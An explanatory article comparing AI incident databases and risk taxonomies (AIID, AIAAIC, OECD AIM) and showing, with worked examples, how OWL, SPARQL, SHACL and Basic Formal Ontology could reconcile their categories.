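# Formal ontologies for AI incident databases and AI risk taxonomies

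## AI incident databases, risk taxonomies and the problem of mismatched categories

An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. Examples include a driverless car hitting a cyclist and a face-recognition match sending the wrong person to jail. Several organisations keep public databases of such events so that engineers, regulators and researchers can learn from them. Other groups publish taxonomies of AI risk, which sort the harms AI might cause into categories. The databases and taxonomies cover many of the same harms, but different people drew up the categories for different readers, and the categories don't match.

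One possible remedy for mismatched categories is a formal ontology, which in computing means a machine-readable set of classes and relations, with logical statements that partly define them. Medical researchers have built many ontologies to combine records from different sources. Whether the same approach can work for AI incidents depends a good deal on what the records look like now and what people want them to share.

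### The three main databases

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a US nonprofit, runs the AI Incident Database (AIID). In his talk *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor (2026), the nonprofit's executive director, traced the project to a spreadsheet in 2018. Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or similar document, and human editors review it. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to distinguish reports from incident IDs. A report is a source document. An incident ID is the editors' own short account of one event, and they attach every report about that event to it. A second newspaper's story about a crash, or a court filing a year later, is therefore another report on the same incident.

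The AI Incident Database (AIID) held 6,173 reports in May 2026. By September, the incident numbers on its home page had reached 1,697, though there may be slightly fewer live records because editors sometimes merge duplicates. Much of this is the work of the lead editor, Daniel Atherton, whom the leaderboard on the *About* page credits with 902 new incidents. The next named contributor has 93. Relying so heavily on one editor probably helps consistency, but it also makes it hard to know how another editor would have sorted the same material.

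The AIAAIC Repository takes its name from "AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies". It grew out of a list of such cases kept by Charlie Pownall, who worked in reputation management. According to OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, it began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk and later became an independent public-interest resource. Members of the public can submit cases through AIAAIC's *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy* form, and reviewers check each submission against the repository's user guide. On the form, AIAAIC especially requests cases with demonstrable harm and cases where secrecy about a system fed a backlash. A public dispute over an opaque algorithm can apparently be included even if nobody has identified an injury or loss.

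*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) reports that the AIAAIC Repository holds more than 1,500 incidents and issues. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) counts 2,872 separate incidents since 2016 in the AIID and AIAAIC together, as of early September 2026.

The third database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. Software does nearly all of the work. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a daily process:

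- A news-monitoring platform called Event Registry reads more than 150,000 articles a day, groups those about the same happening into events, and passes on the events that involve AI.
- One language model filters out events that look irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
- The models then classify the individual articles in the same way, and if the articles disagree with the event's label, the most common label among them wins.
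- Another model writes a title and summary and fills in fields such as harm type and affected stakeholders, working from three of the articles.
- Software compares the new event with the ten most similar ones already in AIM, and a model decides whether to merge them.

AIM collects articles about an event for four days. The OECD concedes that later articles will probably end up as a separate event. So a lawsuit over a crash may well become a new incident in AIM, while an AIID editor would file it under the original incident.

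In early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards, more than ten times the AIID's total. This comparison overstates how many more incidents AIM lists, because hazards are events in which harm has not happened. Growth in AIM's numbers also does not by itself show that AI is becoming more dangerous. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that AIM's rising monthly counts reflect changes in media attention and in how widely people use AI, as well as changes in how often that use does harm.

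### What counts as an incident

Atherton and McGregor define an AI incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system is implicated. A system is implicated only if the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without it.

The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm: harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human or other legal rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment.

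One difference is the word "alleged". AIID editors record what sources allege without trying to settle whether it is true, whereas the OECD's wording requires that the harm took place, though in practice AIM's models also rely on press coverage. The larger difference is in how they classify near misses. Perset and Aranda call an event that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident" an AI hazard, and they include near misses in this category. The AIID counts near misses as incidents, and uses the term "AI issue" for harm that has "yet to occur or be detected".

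The AIID also has a narrow idea of what a near miss is. Something outside the system has to have prevented the harm. If a built-in safeguard did its job, the event usually doesn't qualify. Applying both sets of definitions to examples from the AIID guide gives this:

| Event | AIID | OECD definitions |
|---|---|---|
| An automated driving system causes a collision | Incident | Incident |
| A robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power | Incident (near harm) | Hazard (near miss) |
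| A robot detects its own fault and shuts down | Usually not near harm | Hazard, if injury was plausible |
| A paper shows that a class of models is open to a theoretical attack | Issue | Hazard, if harm is plausible |

The labels that AIM's models assign don't always follow the OECD's own definitions. On 5 December 2026 AIM carried a record about an 81-year-old man in Miaoli, Taiwan, whom a scammer had tried to cheat with AI-generated photos. Bank staff and police stepped in before he lost any money. Under the OECD definitions in Perset and Aranda's paper, this is a near miss and so a hazard. AIM's models labelled it an incident, with the explanation that the harm was "narrowly averted" but the system had played a direct role. That label matches the AIID's definition instead, since Atherton and McGregor use a nearly identical case, a voice-cloning scam that a bank employee interrupts, as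 an example of near harm.

People at the AIID have known about the mismatch for some time. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) expected "hazard" to become the dominant term and planned to harmonise the AIID's "issues" with it. The October 2026 edition of the guide still uses the term "issues". Renaming them would not be enough to resolve the mismatch, because one database would still classify near misses as incidents and the other would classify them as hazards.

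The OECD's four kinds of harm also overlap. Perset and Aranda note that intellectual property violations can fall under legal rights, property or both. Harm to an election counts as disruption of critical infrastructure if the country treats elections as critical infrastructure, and otherwise as harm to communities. Two people in different countries could therefore apply the definition correctly and still classify the same kind of event differently.

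### Incident taxonomies and risk taxonomies

An incident taxonomy classifies past events, each with a date, a place and usually a victim, so someone with enough evidence could check whether a label is right. The AI Incident Database (AIID) hosts two well-known taxonomies. The AI Harm Taxonomy, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), separates tangible harms such as injury from intangible ones, and harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur. The Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) taxonomy describes what a system was for, how it worked and what technically went wrong, and it records how confident the person classifying the incident is. Both taxonomies are slow to apply. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, the AIID held more than 750 incidents, of which 214 had CSET labels and 188 had GMF labels.

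A risk taxonomy classifies things that could happen, so a category can be valid even if nothing in it has happened yet, as with some of the worst dangers. One of the best-known taxonomies has 24 subdomains and comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which compiles risks from dozens of earlier frameworks. Allmendinger and colleagues used these subdomains to label AI incidents and compare them with what companies had told investors. Two of the subdomains did not occur among the 1,901 incidents they could match.

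People do use risk categories to label incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues had good reason to do so, because a company's advance warning can only name a kind of harm, and they needed labels that fit both warnings and events. The MIT AI Risk Repository team labels AIID incidents by both risk domain and ten types of harm. These two labels aren't interchangeable, because they describe different aspects of an incident. If a driverless car misreads a stop sign and hits a cyclist, a risk category may describe the failure in the car's software, while a harm category describes what happened to the cyclist.

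### From a list of terms to an ontology

People call many kinds of category systems taxonomies or ontologies. The distinction matters here because each kind of system lets software do something that simpler kinds don't.

Atherton and McGregor's guide includes a list of terms that gives each thing one agreed name. Editors should write "Automated driving systems (ADS)" whatever the news story calls the technology, and can use "Road users" for the drivers, cyclists and pedestrians it affects. A search for the agreed term then finds every record that carries it. The list does not specify how the terms relate to one another.

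A taxonomy arranges the terms from broad to narrow. The taxonomy by Abercrombie and colleagues has nine broad categories of harm, with 69 narrower ones beneath them. A search for a broad category can include everything under it, so a search for bodily harms can find the cyclist's broken arm even if the searcher doesn't list every kind of injury.

A schema specifies the fields in a record and the values each may take. The AIID has separate fields for who developed a system, who deployed it, who suffered the harm and which systems were involved. All of these fields draw on one registry of names, so a company can be the developer in one record and the victim in another, and software can tell its role from the field. A schema can also require editors to enter a date. But it can't ensure that "harmed party" means the same thing in two databases, because that depends on instructions in English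 and on the people who follow them.

An ontology adds axioms, which are logical statements about the classes and relations. For example, one axiom might be that every injury is a physical harm, and another that no event is both a near miss and a completed harm. A program called a reasoner can then infer from the cyclist's injury that the event involved physical harm, even if no editor ticked that box. It can also report a contradiction if one source calls the collision a near miss and another calls it a completed harm. However, somebody has to write the axioms, and the people who supply the data have to accept them.

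Atherton and McGregor call the AIID's tagging scheme a "layered ontology", but they use the term loosely. Their rules are advice to human editors, and an automated reasoner could not derive anything from them as written.

### Three things "shared" can mean

Nearly everyone who works on AI incidents wants shared categories of some kind, and they can mean quite different things by it.

*Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, a 2025 proposal, criticises existing databases for varying in structure and level of detail. The comparison in *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) supports this. AIM has metadata on harm, severity, stakeholders and geography, while AIAAIC's fields cover risk, harm, sector, system and governance. Beyond harm, their fields overlap only in places.

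People who work with AI incident databases may want shared identifiers, so that one code always refers to the same event or company. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, took his model from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures system, which gives each publicly known software flaw a number that security companies can all cite. This works reasonably well within the AI Incident Database (AIID), where editors merge duplicate company names and redirect the retired ones. Identifiers don't carry over between databases, however, and Allmendinger and colleagues had to work out for themselves which records in three databases described the same event.

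Or they may want the same meanings, so that a label applies under the same conditions wherever it appears. The AIID and the OECD define "incident" differently, as the interrupted scam shows.

Two datasets can match in one respect and differ in others. The MIT team labels the AIID's incidents with its own categories, so the identifiers match but the categories differ. Even if the AIID and AIM adopted identical columns, they could still treat near misses differently.

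McGregor originally designed the AIID without "a single shared universal ontology". He did so because the AIID was then a project of the Partnership on AI, whose members, including technology companies and civil society groups, had failed to agree even on endorsing a Google competition meant to reduce bias in computer vision. Instead, each group could attach its own taxonomy under its own prefix, so two groups could use the same word differently without a conflict. McGregor seems to have kept this position. In his 2026 talk he called for many databases, run by many organisations and all sharing their data, and listed common data fields as part of the work still to be done.

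Common fields and common identifiers are a serious alternative to a formal ontology. The fields need only an agreed schema, and the identifiers need a registry that someone maintains. Both probably take less work than writing axioms. An ontology can include fields and identifiers too, but it is distinctive in providing shared meaning, so the case for building one depends largely on whether there are questions that people can't answer without it. Any scheme for linking the databases can be judged by whether it provides common fields, common identifiers or shared meaning.

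### Counting the injured

A regulator might reasonably want to use all three databases together to count how many people AI systems physically injured in 2025. At present, this would take a lot of work by hand. The count would cover only reported injuries, and Atherton and McGregor warn researchers against treating the AIID as a census.

Finding the right records is already awkward. AIM has a harm-type field with values for physical injury and death, but in December 2026 the records with those values included one about Tesla's plans for driverless cars, whose summary noted that no harm had occurred, and one about an investor's warning that AI could cause human extinction. Both are hazards, so excluding hazards removes them, but near misses that AIM's models have classified as incidents would remain. The AIID's core fields record who was harmed but not the type of harm, so an analyst would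 have to read the descriptions or rely on a taxonomy that someone has added.

Duplicates are another problem. A serious crash may well appear in all three databases under unrelated numbers, and it may appear more than once in AIM. On 4 December 2026, AIM listed two separate hazards about the same fall in the price of Bitcoin. Dates are also a problem. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to company filings, 865 had no reported start date, only the date under which a database listed them, so some injuries from 2024 could easily be counted in the total for 2025.

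Some AIID entries describe what happened to one person and others summarise a problem that affected thousands, so the number of entries does not show how many people were harmed. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them. They found 12 matching entries for 2025 and estimated that these represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Even if incident databases agreed on what "incident" means, they would still need a field for the number of people harmed, and sources that report it.

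## How OWL links records and draws conclusions from them

An analyst who wants to count injuries across several databases has to tell the software that an "injury" in one is a kind of "physical harm" in another. The Web Ontology Language (OWL) lets people state this once, in a form that software can apply to every record. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes web standards, released OWL in 2004 and the current version, OWL 2, in 2009. OWL builds on the Resource Description Framework (RDF), an older and simpler W3C standard that provides the format for the records.

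### Statements and identifiers

RDF breaks a record into short statements called triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object, as in "incident 17 / resulted in / a broken wrist". A set of triples is called a graph. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Primer* (2026) attributes much of RDF's usefulness to the fact that one thing can be the object of one triple and the subject of another. The broken wrist is the object of the triple above, and it can be the subject of another that classes it as an injury. Software can then follow the links from the incident to the harm to the person who suffered it, even if those facts came from different tables.

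A number like 17 identifies an incident only within one database. RDF instead uses Internationalized Resource Identifiers (IRIs), which look like web addresses and mean the same thing wherever they appear. People usually shorten them with a prefix, so that `A:17` is incident 17 in database A and `B:17` is an unrelated incident in database B. Categories and relations have IRIs too. If two databases each have a category called "injury", the two categories have different IRIs and are not connected until somebody writes a statement linking them. McGregor's prefixes for the taxonomies in the AI Incident Database (AIID) serve much the same purpose.

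Some things in a record don't need an IRI. Dates and numbers go in as plain values. RDF can represent a person whom no source names with a blank node, which stands for "someone" or "something" without identifying it. Blank nodes are useful in incident records because many victims are anonymous.

A triple can connect only two things, but most incidents involve more. If a hospital uses a company's software to assess a patient and the software makes a mistake, no single triple can link the hospital, the company, the software and the patient. The usual solution is to give the incident its own identifier and link each participant to it separately.

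Merging records from several sources also makes it easy to lose track of who claimed what. RDF lets people put each source's triples in a separate named graph. However, W3C has no standard way to declare that a graph's name stands for its source, so users have to agree on this among themselves. RDF 1.2, which was a candidate standard in April 2026, adds a way to mention a triple without asserting it, which would suit the allegations in the AIID. An editor could record that a newspaper reported the broken wrist without stating that the wrist broke. But OWL 2 predates this feature and has no rules for it.

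### Classes and axioms

OWL treats a category, or class, as a set of things, and calls the members of the set its instances. Axioms are statements about how the sets relate. The notation in this table is a simplified form of Manchester syntax, one of several ways to write OWL:

| Construct | Example in plain words | Notation |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | Incident 17 in database A is an incident | `A:17 type Incident` |
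| Subclass | Every injury is a physical harm | `Injury SubClassOf PhysicalHarm` |
| Equivalence | Road users and traffic participants are the same things | `RoadUser EquivalentTo TrafficParticipant` |
| Disjointness | Nothing is both a near miss and a completed harm | `NearMiss DisjointWith CompletedHarm` |
| "Some" restriction | Anything that resulted in at least one physical harm | `resultedIn some PhysicalHarm` |

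The exact meaning of these lines comes from set theory. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Semantics* (2026) starts from the idea of an interpretation, which is roughly one way the world could be. An interpretation assigns a thing to every name, a set of things to every class and a set of pairs to every relation. The subclass axiom is true in an interpretation if the set of injuries lies wholly inside the set of physical harms, or in symbols:

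Injury ⊆ PhysicalHarm

Equivalence means that each set lies inside the other, so they have the same members. Disjointness means that the two sets have no members in common. The "some" restriction describes a new set:

{ x : there is at least one y such that x resultedIn y, and y ∈ PhysicalHarm }

A graph entails a statement if the statement is true in every interpretation in which the whole graph is true. A reasoner works out what a graph entails. Most of the behaviour that surprises newcomers to OWL comes from the word "every" in this definition.

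The reasoner uses only the axioms, so it would reach the same conclusions if someone replaced the English name `Injury` with `X93` throughout. The axioms never capture everything that people mean by a word like "injury". OWL doesn't supply any classes for describing the world, so a project has to write its own or start from an existing set, such as the very general classes of Basic Formal Ontology (BFO).

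### Two records and one query

Suppose a fictional database A has a record of a warehouse robot that broke a worker's wrist, and its editors class the harm as an injury. Database B, also fictional, has a record of a robot that hurt someone in a warehouse, and its editors use the broader label "physical harm". Somebody has converted both databases to RDF and agreed on a shared relation, `resultedIn`, for the link between an incident and its harm. Leaving out the prefixes on classes and relations, the data look like this:

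```
A:17        type         Incident
A:17        resultedIn   A:harm17
A:harm17    type         Injury

B:402       type         Incident
B:402       resultedIn   B:harm402
B:harm402   type         PhysicalHarm
```

The analyst adds two axioms. One makes every injury a physical harm. The other defines a physical-harm incident as any incident that resulted in some physical harm.

```
Injury SubClassOf PhysicalHarm
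PhysicalHarmIncident EquivalentTo (Incident and (resultedIn some PhysicalHarm))
```

Neither database uses the class `PhysicalHarmIncident`. The reasoner works out which records belong to it:

1. `A:harm17` is an injury, and every injury is a physical harm, so `A:harm17` is a physical harm.
2. `A:17` resulted in `A:harm17`, so `A:17` resulted in some physical harm.
3. `A:17` is also an incident, so it meets the definition of a physical-harm incident.
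4. `B:402` is an incident and resulted in `B:harm402`, which database B's editors have already classed as a physical harm, so `B:402` meets the definition too.

The analyst can now find both records with one query in SPARQL, W3C's query language for RDF. The question mark shows which part the software has to fill in:

```
SELECT ?incident WHERE { ?incident type PhysicalHarmIncident }
```

This query returns `A:17` and `B:402` with a reasoner but nothing without one, because SPARQL on its own only looks for triples that are already in the data. W3C's *SPARQL 1.2 Entailment Regimes* (2026) includes a similar example, in which a search for publications finds one book by simple matching. It finds three when the software also applies two axioms, that every article is a publication and that anything a publisher publishes is a publication.

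The direction of each axiom matters. A "physical harm" in database B could be a death or an illness. B's editors didn't record which kind `B:harm402` was, and no axiom can recover that detail, so the reasoner doesn't conclude that it is an injury. A query for injuries would return only the one in database A. If the analyst had declared the two classes equivalent, the reasoner would have classified every physical harm in database B as an injury.

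The definition of `PhysicalHarmIncident`, however, must be an equivalence. If it used `SubClassOf` instead, the axiom would mean only that every physical-harm incident resulted in some physical harm. A reasoner could not infer from it that every incident with a physical harm belongs to the class, so the query would again return nothing.

An equivalence also supports inferences in the other direction. If B's editors had labelled `B:402` a physical-harm incident but entered no harm, the reasoner would infer that some physical harm took place. A query for harms still wouldn't list that harm, because W3C's rules require answers to appear in the data.

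With only two databases and two labels, OWL probably saves no work, because the analyst could search for "injury or physical harm". W3C describes two methods for building such a system. In one, the software does that same search by expanding the query into all the narrower terms. In the other, it works out the extra triples in advance and stores them with the data. A lookup table from narrow labels to broad ones would also be enough for the first axiom. OWL saves more work as the number of categories grows and when definitions combine several conditions, because people write each axiom once and every later query can use it.

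### Missing facts

Suppose that database A has another record, about a robot that left its marked lane. Nobody has filled in a harm, so the data contain only this:

```
A:18   type   Incident
```

The reasoner doesn't class `A:18` as a physical-harm incident. But it doesn't class it as harmless either, even if the ontology has a class for that purpose:

```
HarmlessIncident EquivalentTo (Incident and not (resultedIn some Harm))
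```

The robot hit someone in some of the interpretations that fit the data and hit nobody in others. Neither conclusion follows, because neither is true in all of them. This is the open-world assumption, under which a fact missing from the data is unknown rather than false. Ordinary databases usually make the closed-world assumption, which treats missing facts as false, so a search for incidents without a harm would return `A:18`.

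The open-world assumption seems the safer one for AI incidents. Software that treated the lack of a harm type in the AIID's core fields as an absence of harm would conclude that most of the database was harmless. The drawback is that negative questions become hard to answer. A reasoner can list the incidents that hurt nobody only if someone has checked and entered a statement like this for each one:

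```
A:18   type   not (resultedIn some Harm)
```

SPARQL has an operator for finding incidents with no recorded harm. This is useful for finding gaps in the records, but it doesn't show whether any harm occurred in the warehouse.

Another consequence is that new facts never cancel old conclusions. If a court filing a year later reveals that the robot in `A:18` injured someone, an editor can add the injury and the reasoner will classify the incident accordingly, without withdrawing any earlier conclusion. For the same reason, OWL can't express a default, such as "assume the developer also deployed the system unless a source states otherwise". It also can't handle corrections. If a newspaper retracts its story, somebody has to delete the old statement, because adding the corrected one leaves both in place.

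### Two names for one event

`A:17` and `B:402` both describe a robot hurting someone in a warehouse, and they may well describe the same accident. Many computer systems make the unique-name assumption, under which different names always refer to different things. OWL doesn't make this assumption, so two names may refer to the same thing or to different things. This suits data from many publishers. In an example from W3C's primer, Leonardo da Vinci has different IRIs in different collections. An OWL `sameAs` statement can record that these IRIs refer to one person.

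It makes counting harder, though. Suppose an inspector wants to find companies with at least two physical-harm incidents:

```
RepeatCompany EquivalentTo (Company and (involvedIn min 2 PhysicalHarmIncident))
```

If one company's robots were involved in both `A:17` and `B:402`, the reasoner still won't put the company in this class, because there may have been only one accident. Somebody first has to state that there were two:

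```
A:17   differentFrom   B:402
```

If the records turn out to describe the same accident, the right statement is `A:17 sameAs B:402`. Everything recorded under either name then applies to both, so a mistaken `sameAs` would mix up the facts of two separate accidents.

SPARQL's counting function, by contrast, would report two incidents, because it counts the answers a query finds and each name is a separate answer. In one of W3C's examples, a book has one author with an IRI and another who is only a blank node. The function counts two authors, although the data doesn't rule out that they are the same person. A regulator who ran such a count over three merged incident databases would get the number of identifiers, which could be much higher than the number of incidents.

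OWL has a shorthand that declares everything on a list to be different from everything else on it, so the AIID's 1,697 incidents would not need a separate statement for each of their approximately 1.4 million pairs. Such a list would be reasonable for the AIID, where editors merge duplicates, but riskier for the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), where duplicates can remain. There is no such shortcut between databases, so a person or program has to compare the records.

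Axioms can also lead a reasoner to merge names by itself. Suppose the ontology states that each police report concerns at most one incident, and the data link the same report to both `A:17` and `B:402`. The reasoner infers that `A:17` and `B:402` are the same incident, because otherwise the axiom would be false. It doesn't report an error, though many people would expect one. If the police had covered two accidents in one report, the conclusion would be wrong because the axiom was wrong.

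### Contradictions between sources

Now suppose that the company operating the robot publishes its own log, C, in which the accident from `A:17` appears as `C:9`. According to the log, nobody got hurt. The analyst enters:

```
C:9   type     HarmlessIncident
C:9   sameAs   A:17
```

If the ontology also states that every physical harm is a harm, the merged data imply that `A:17` both did and did not result in a harm, so no interpretation makes all the data true. A graph entails a statement unless some interpretation makes the graph true and the statement false. No such interpretation exists here, so the merged data entail every statement, including that `B:402` was harmless and that the worker's wrist is a company.

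Logicians call this principle *ex falso quodlibet*, "from a falsehood, anything". W3C cautions that the principle doesn't make it necessary, "or even permissible", to draw conclusions from contradictory data. A system may instead refuse the query or issue a warning. Several of W3C's sets of reasoning rules for SPARQL, including one of the two for OWL, allow this but don't require it. For the simpler rules, W3C makes it optional because checking all the data can be slow. It expects that a system that skips the check will most likely give the answers that follow from some consistent part of the data.

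A contradiction is therefore more likely to leave a question unanswered, or to make the answer depend on which statements the software happened to use, than to produce an absurd answer. This is still a serious problem for incident data, because sources about accidents often disagree. A single disputed injury in AIM could stop a strict reasoner from answering questions about any of its thousands of records.

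A contradiction can also be useful, because it shows editors that two sources disagree, and common ontology tools can list the statements that clash. To find contradictions without disrupting reasoning over the rest of the data, a project can keep each source in its own graph and check for contradictions before merging. It can also record what each source alleges and assert only undisputed facts. Both options take more work than loading everything into one graph, and the second leaves the reasoner with fewer facts to use.

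### What OWL leaves out

OWL's designers could have chosen first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists", which can express far more than OWL. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine in every case whether a conclusion follows from a set of first-order statements. A program might run for a week on a question about an incident, and nobody could tell whether it would ever finish.

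OWL 2 DL, the version of OWL that most reasoners support, is based on a decidable description logic, meaning that a program can always determine in a finite time whether a conclusion follows. Most description logics are restricted parts of first-order logic, and researchers designed many of them to be decidable. OWL also has a less restricted version in which, for example, a class can be an instance of another class. W3C notes that queries in this version are not guaranteed to finish.

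Reasoning in a decidable language can still be slow, so W3C also defines three smaller versions of OWL 2, called profiles. OWL 2 EL is for ontologies with very many classes, and its basic reasoning time grows only polynomially with the size of the ontology. OWL 2 QL is for very large amounts of data and can run on top of an ordinary relational database. OWL 2 RL suits rule-based software. The two axioms that link the warehouse records fit within EL. With some tens of thousands of AI incidents, computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

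The restrictions exclude some definitions that people who study AI incidents might want, such as the class of incidents in which a company's system hurt one of the company's own employees. An OWL class can't in general require two chains of relations to end at the same thing, in this case the company that both deployed the system and employed the victim. A SPARQL query can easily find such incidents if the data identify everyone involved, but the reasoner can't use the category in further inferences.

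OWL 2 DL also limits counting. If one event is part of a second, and the second is part of a third, then the first is part of the third. An ontology can include this rule for the relation "part of", but OWL 2 DL then forbids number restrictions on that relation. The ontology therefore can't also define a class of incidents with at least three parts, which is a drawback when the definition of an AI incident includes a series of events.

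OWL has no degrees of class membership and no probabilities. An event either belongs to the class of physical-harm incidents or it doesn't, even if the harm was a slight bruise. An editor can attach a number to a record, such as a severity of 2 out of 5 or a 70% confidence that an AI system was involved, but the reasoner treats it like any other number. It can't combine two uncertain reports into a more confident one, or calculate how likely it is that a company has had two incidents.

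Keeping OWL decidable only partly explains this last gap. Researchers have developed fuzzy description logics, which allow partial membership, and probabilistic ones, and some of these are decidable. But W3C built OWL on classical logic, in which every statement is either true or false in a given interpretation. Someone who needs probabilities has to calculate them outside OWL and add the results as data.

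### Checking for missing fields with SHACL

People who run an incident database also want to know whether editors have filled in the required fields. OWL is of little help with this, although it seems to have the right tools. An ontology might contain this axiom:

```
Incident SubClassOf (startDate some date)
```

The axiom means that every incident has a start date. The record for `A:17` doesn't include one, but the reasoner doesn't report an error. It infers that `A:17` has a start date that isn't in the data, which is true but not useful.

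Restrictions on what a relation can apply to work in much the same way. Suppose the ontology states that anything that results in a harm is an incident, and an editor mistakenly records that a newspaper article resulted in the broken wrist. The reasoner infers that the article is an incident. It would report a contradiction only if another axiom made articles and incidents disjoint.

For checks of this kind W3C has a separate language, the Shapes Constraint Language (SHACL), which became a standard in 2017. W3C's *SHACL 1.2 Core* (2026) is a draft of the next version. A SHACL shape selects some of the things in the data and sets conditions that they have to meet. This one requires a start date for every incident:

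```
:IncidentShape  a  sh:NodeShape ;
    sh:targetClass  :Incident ;
    sh:property  [ sh:path  :startDate ;
                   sh:minCount  1 ;
                   sh:datatype  xsd:date ] .
```

The `targetClass` line selects all incidents. The lines after it name the field and require it to have at least one value, with every value a date. SHACL software compares the data with the shape and produces a validation report. For the warehouse data, the report would show that the data don't conform and list `A:17`, `A:18` and `B:402`, with the field and the failed condition for each. The software isn't allowed to change the data during validation.

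An OWL reasoner with the axiom about start dates would have accepted all 865 incidents for which Allmendinger and colleagues found no reported start date, whereas a SHACL check would have listed every one. The check couldn't have supplied the dates, and for many of these incidents the news reports may not contain one. SHACL lets a project grade a missing value as a violation, a warning or merely information. By default, data with any of these fails the check, but software can let users change that.

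SHACL also counts differently from OWL. If a shape allows each police report to concern at most one incident, and a report concerns both `A:17` and `B:402`, SHACL software treats the two names as two values and reports an error. An equivalently worded OWL axiom would lead a reasoner to infer that both names refer to the same incident. Which is better depends on whether the project trusts the rule or the data more. An error message for a person to review is probably better for records that editors and language models have compiled from news stories.

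A project that uses both languages has to be careful about the order in which it runs the OWL reasoner and the SHACL check. Suppose a shape requires every physical-harm incident to have a number of people hurt. SHACL software takes account of subclasses when it selects its targets, but W3C doesn't require it to do any further reasoning. No record in the warehouse data has the class `PhysicalHarmIncident` until an OWL reasoner adds it. If the SHACL check runs first, the shape selects nothing, and the check reports no errors even though all of those numbers are missing. The project can specify that a shape depends on a certain kind of reasoning, and software that can't do that reasoning then has to signal a failure. It is simpler to run the reasoner first, save its conclusions and check the result.

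SHACL may eventually handle some of the inference now done with OWL. W3C's First Public Working Draft of SHACL 1.2 Rules adds rules that derive new triples from existing ones. For example, one rule could classify any incident that resulted in a physical harm as a physical-harm incident. If the draft becomes a standard, a project that needs only simple inferences like those in the warehouse example might be able to use SHACL alone.

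## What Basic Formal Ontology adds

OWL supplies no classes for describing the world, so two projects can both write valid OWL and still disagree about what sort of thing an incident is. If one treats an incident as an event and the other treats it as a document about an event, their merged data will mix events and documents under the word "incident". An upper-level ontology is a set of very general classes, such as object and process, that both projects can start from.

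Basic Formal Ontology (BFO), which the philosopher Barry Smith and his collaborators first released in 2002, is one of the most widely used top-level ontologies. It has 38 classes, none of them specific to a subject such as physics or medicine (Otte, Beverley and Ruttenberg, *Basic Formal Ontology*, 2021). According to *Grounding Realizable Entities* (2024), more than 600 open-source ontology projects use BFO, many of them in biology and medicine, and it is the "baseline standard" for ontologies in US defence and intelligence agencies.

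### Things that persist and things that happen

BFO divides nearly everything into continuants and occurrents. A continuant persists through time and is wholly present whenever it exists. An occurrent unfolds in time and has temporal parts, such as a beginning and a middle.

The warehouse robot that broke a worker's wrist is a continuant, and so is the worker. The whole robot is present at noon and again at one o'clock, even if somebody replaces its arm in between. The accident is an occurrent, because the robot's swing, the impact and the worker's fall are stages of it. Continuants participate in occurrents, so the robot and the worker both participated in the accident.

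BFO's rule that nothing can be both a continuant and an occurrent can catch mistakes. In the earlier example, an editor recorded that a newspaper article resulted in the broken wrist, and the reasoner inferred that the article was an incident. If the ontology places incidents under BFO's processes, which are occurrents, and articles under its continuants, the same mistake produces a contradiction that the editor can find and fix. A project could write its own axiom that nothing is both an incident and an article, but with BFO the rule covers every class it places under either category.

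*Two Approaches to the Identity of Processes in BFO* (2023) notes that many upper-level ontologies make the same division. It also describes BFO's account of processes as relatively underspecified, which makes incidents harder to count. For example, if a robot hits two workers a minute apart, an editor could record one accident, two accidents, or one accident with two parts, since BFO allows one process to be part of another.

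### The classes an incident model needs

Five of BFO's classes do most of the work in describing an incident. The definitions here simplify those that Otte and colleagues give:

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Material entity | Something that has matter as a part for as long as it exists | A robot, a worker |
| Role | Something its bearer has because of its circumstances and can lose without changing physically | Being an employee |
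| Disposition | Something its bearer has because of its physical make-up and can lose only by changing physically | The fragility of a bone |
| Process | An occurrent that has stages and, at some time, a material entity taking part | A collision |
| Generically dependent continuant | Content or a pattern that several copies can share | A news article, a dataset, a computer program |

Roles and dispositions can't exist without a bearer. *Capabilities* (2024) explains that they also may never be realized, so a bone can be fragile all its life and never break. A worker can lose the role of employee without changing physically, but a bone has to change physically to lose its disposition to break. BFO treats a function as a disposition that its bearer has because evolution or a designer shaped the bearer to do something.

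Separating people from their roles is useful in incident records. In BFO, "medical doctor" is shorthand for a person with a doctor's role rather than a basic kind of thing. "Developer" and "victim" can likewise be roles that a company has rather than kinds of company.

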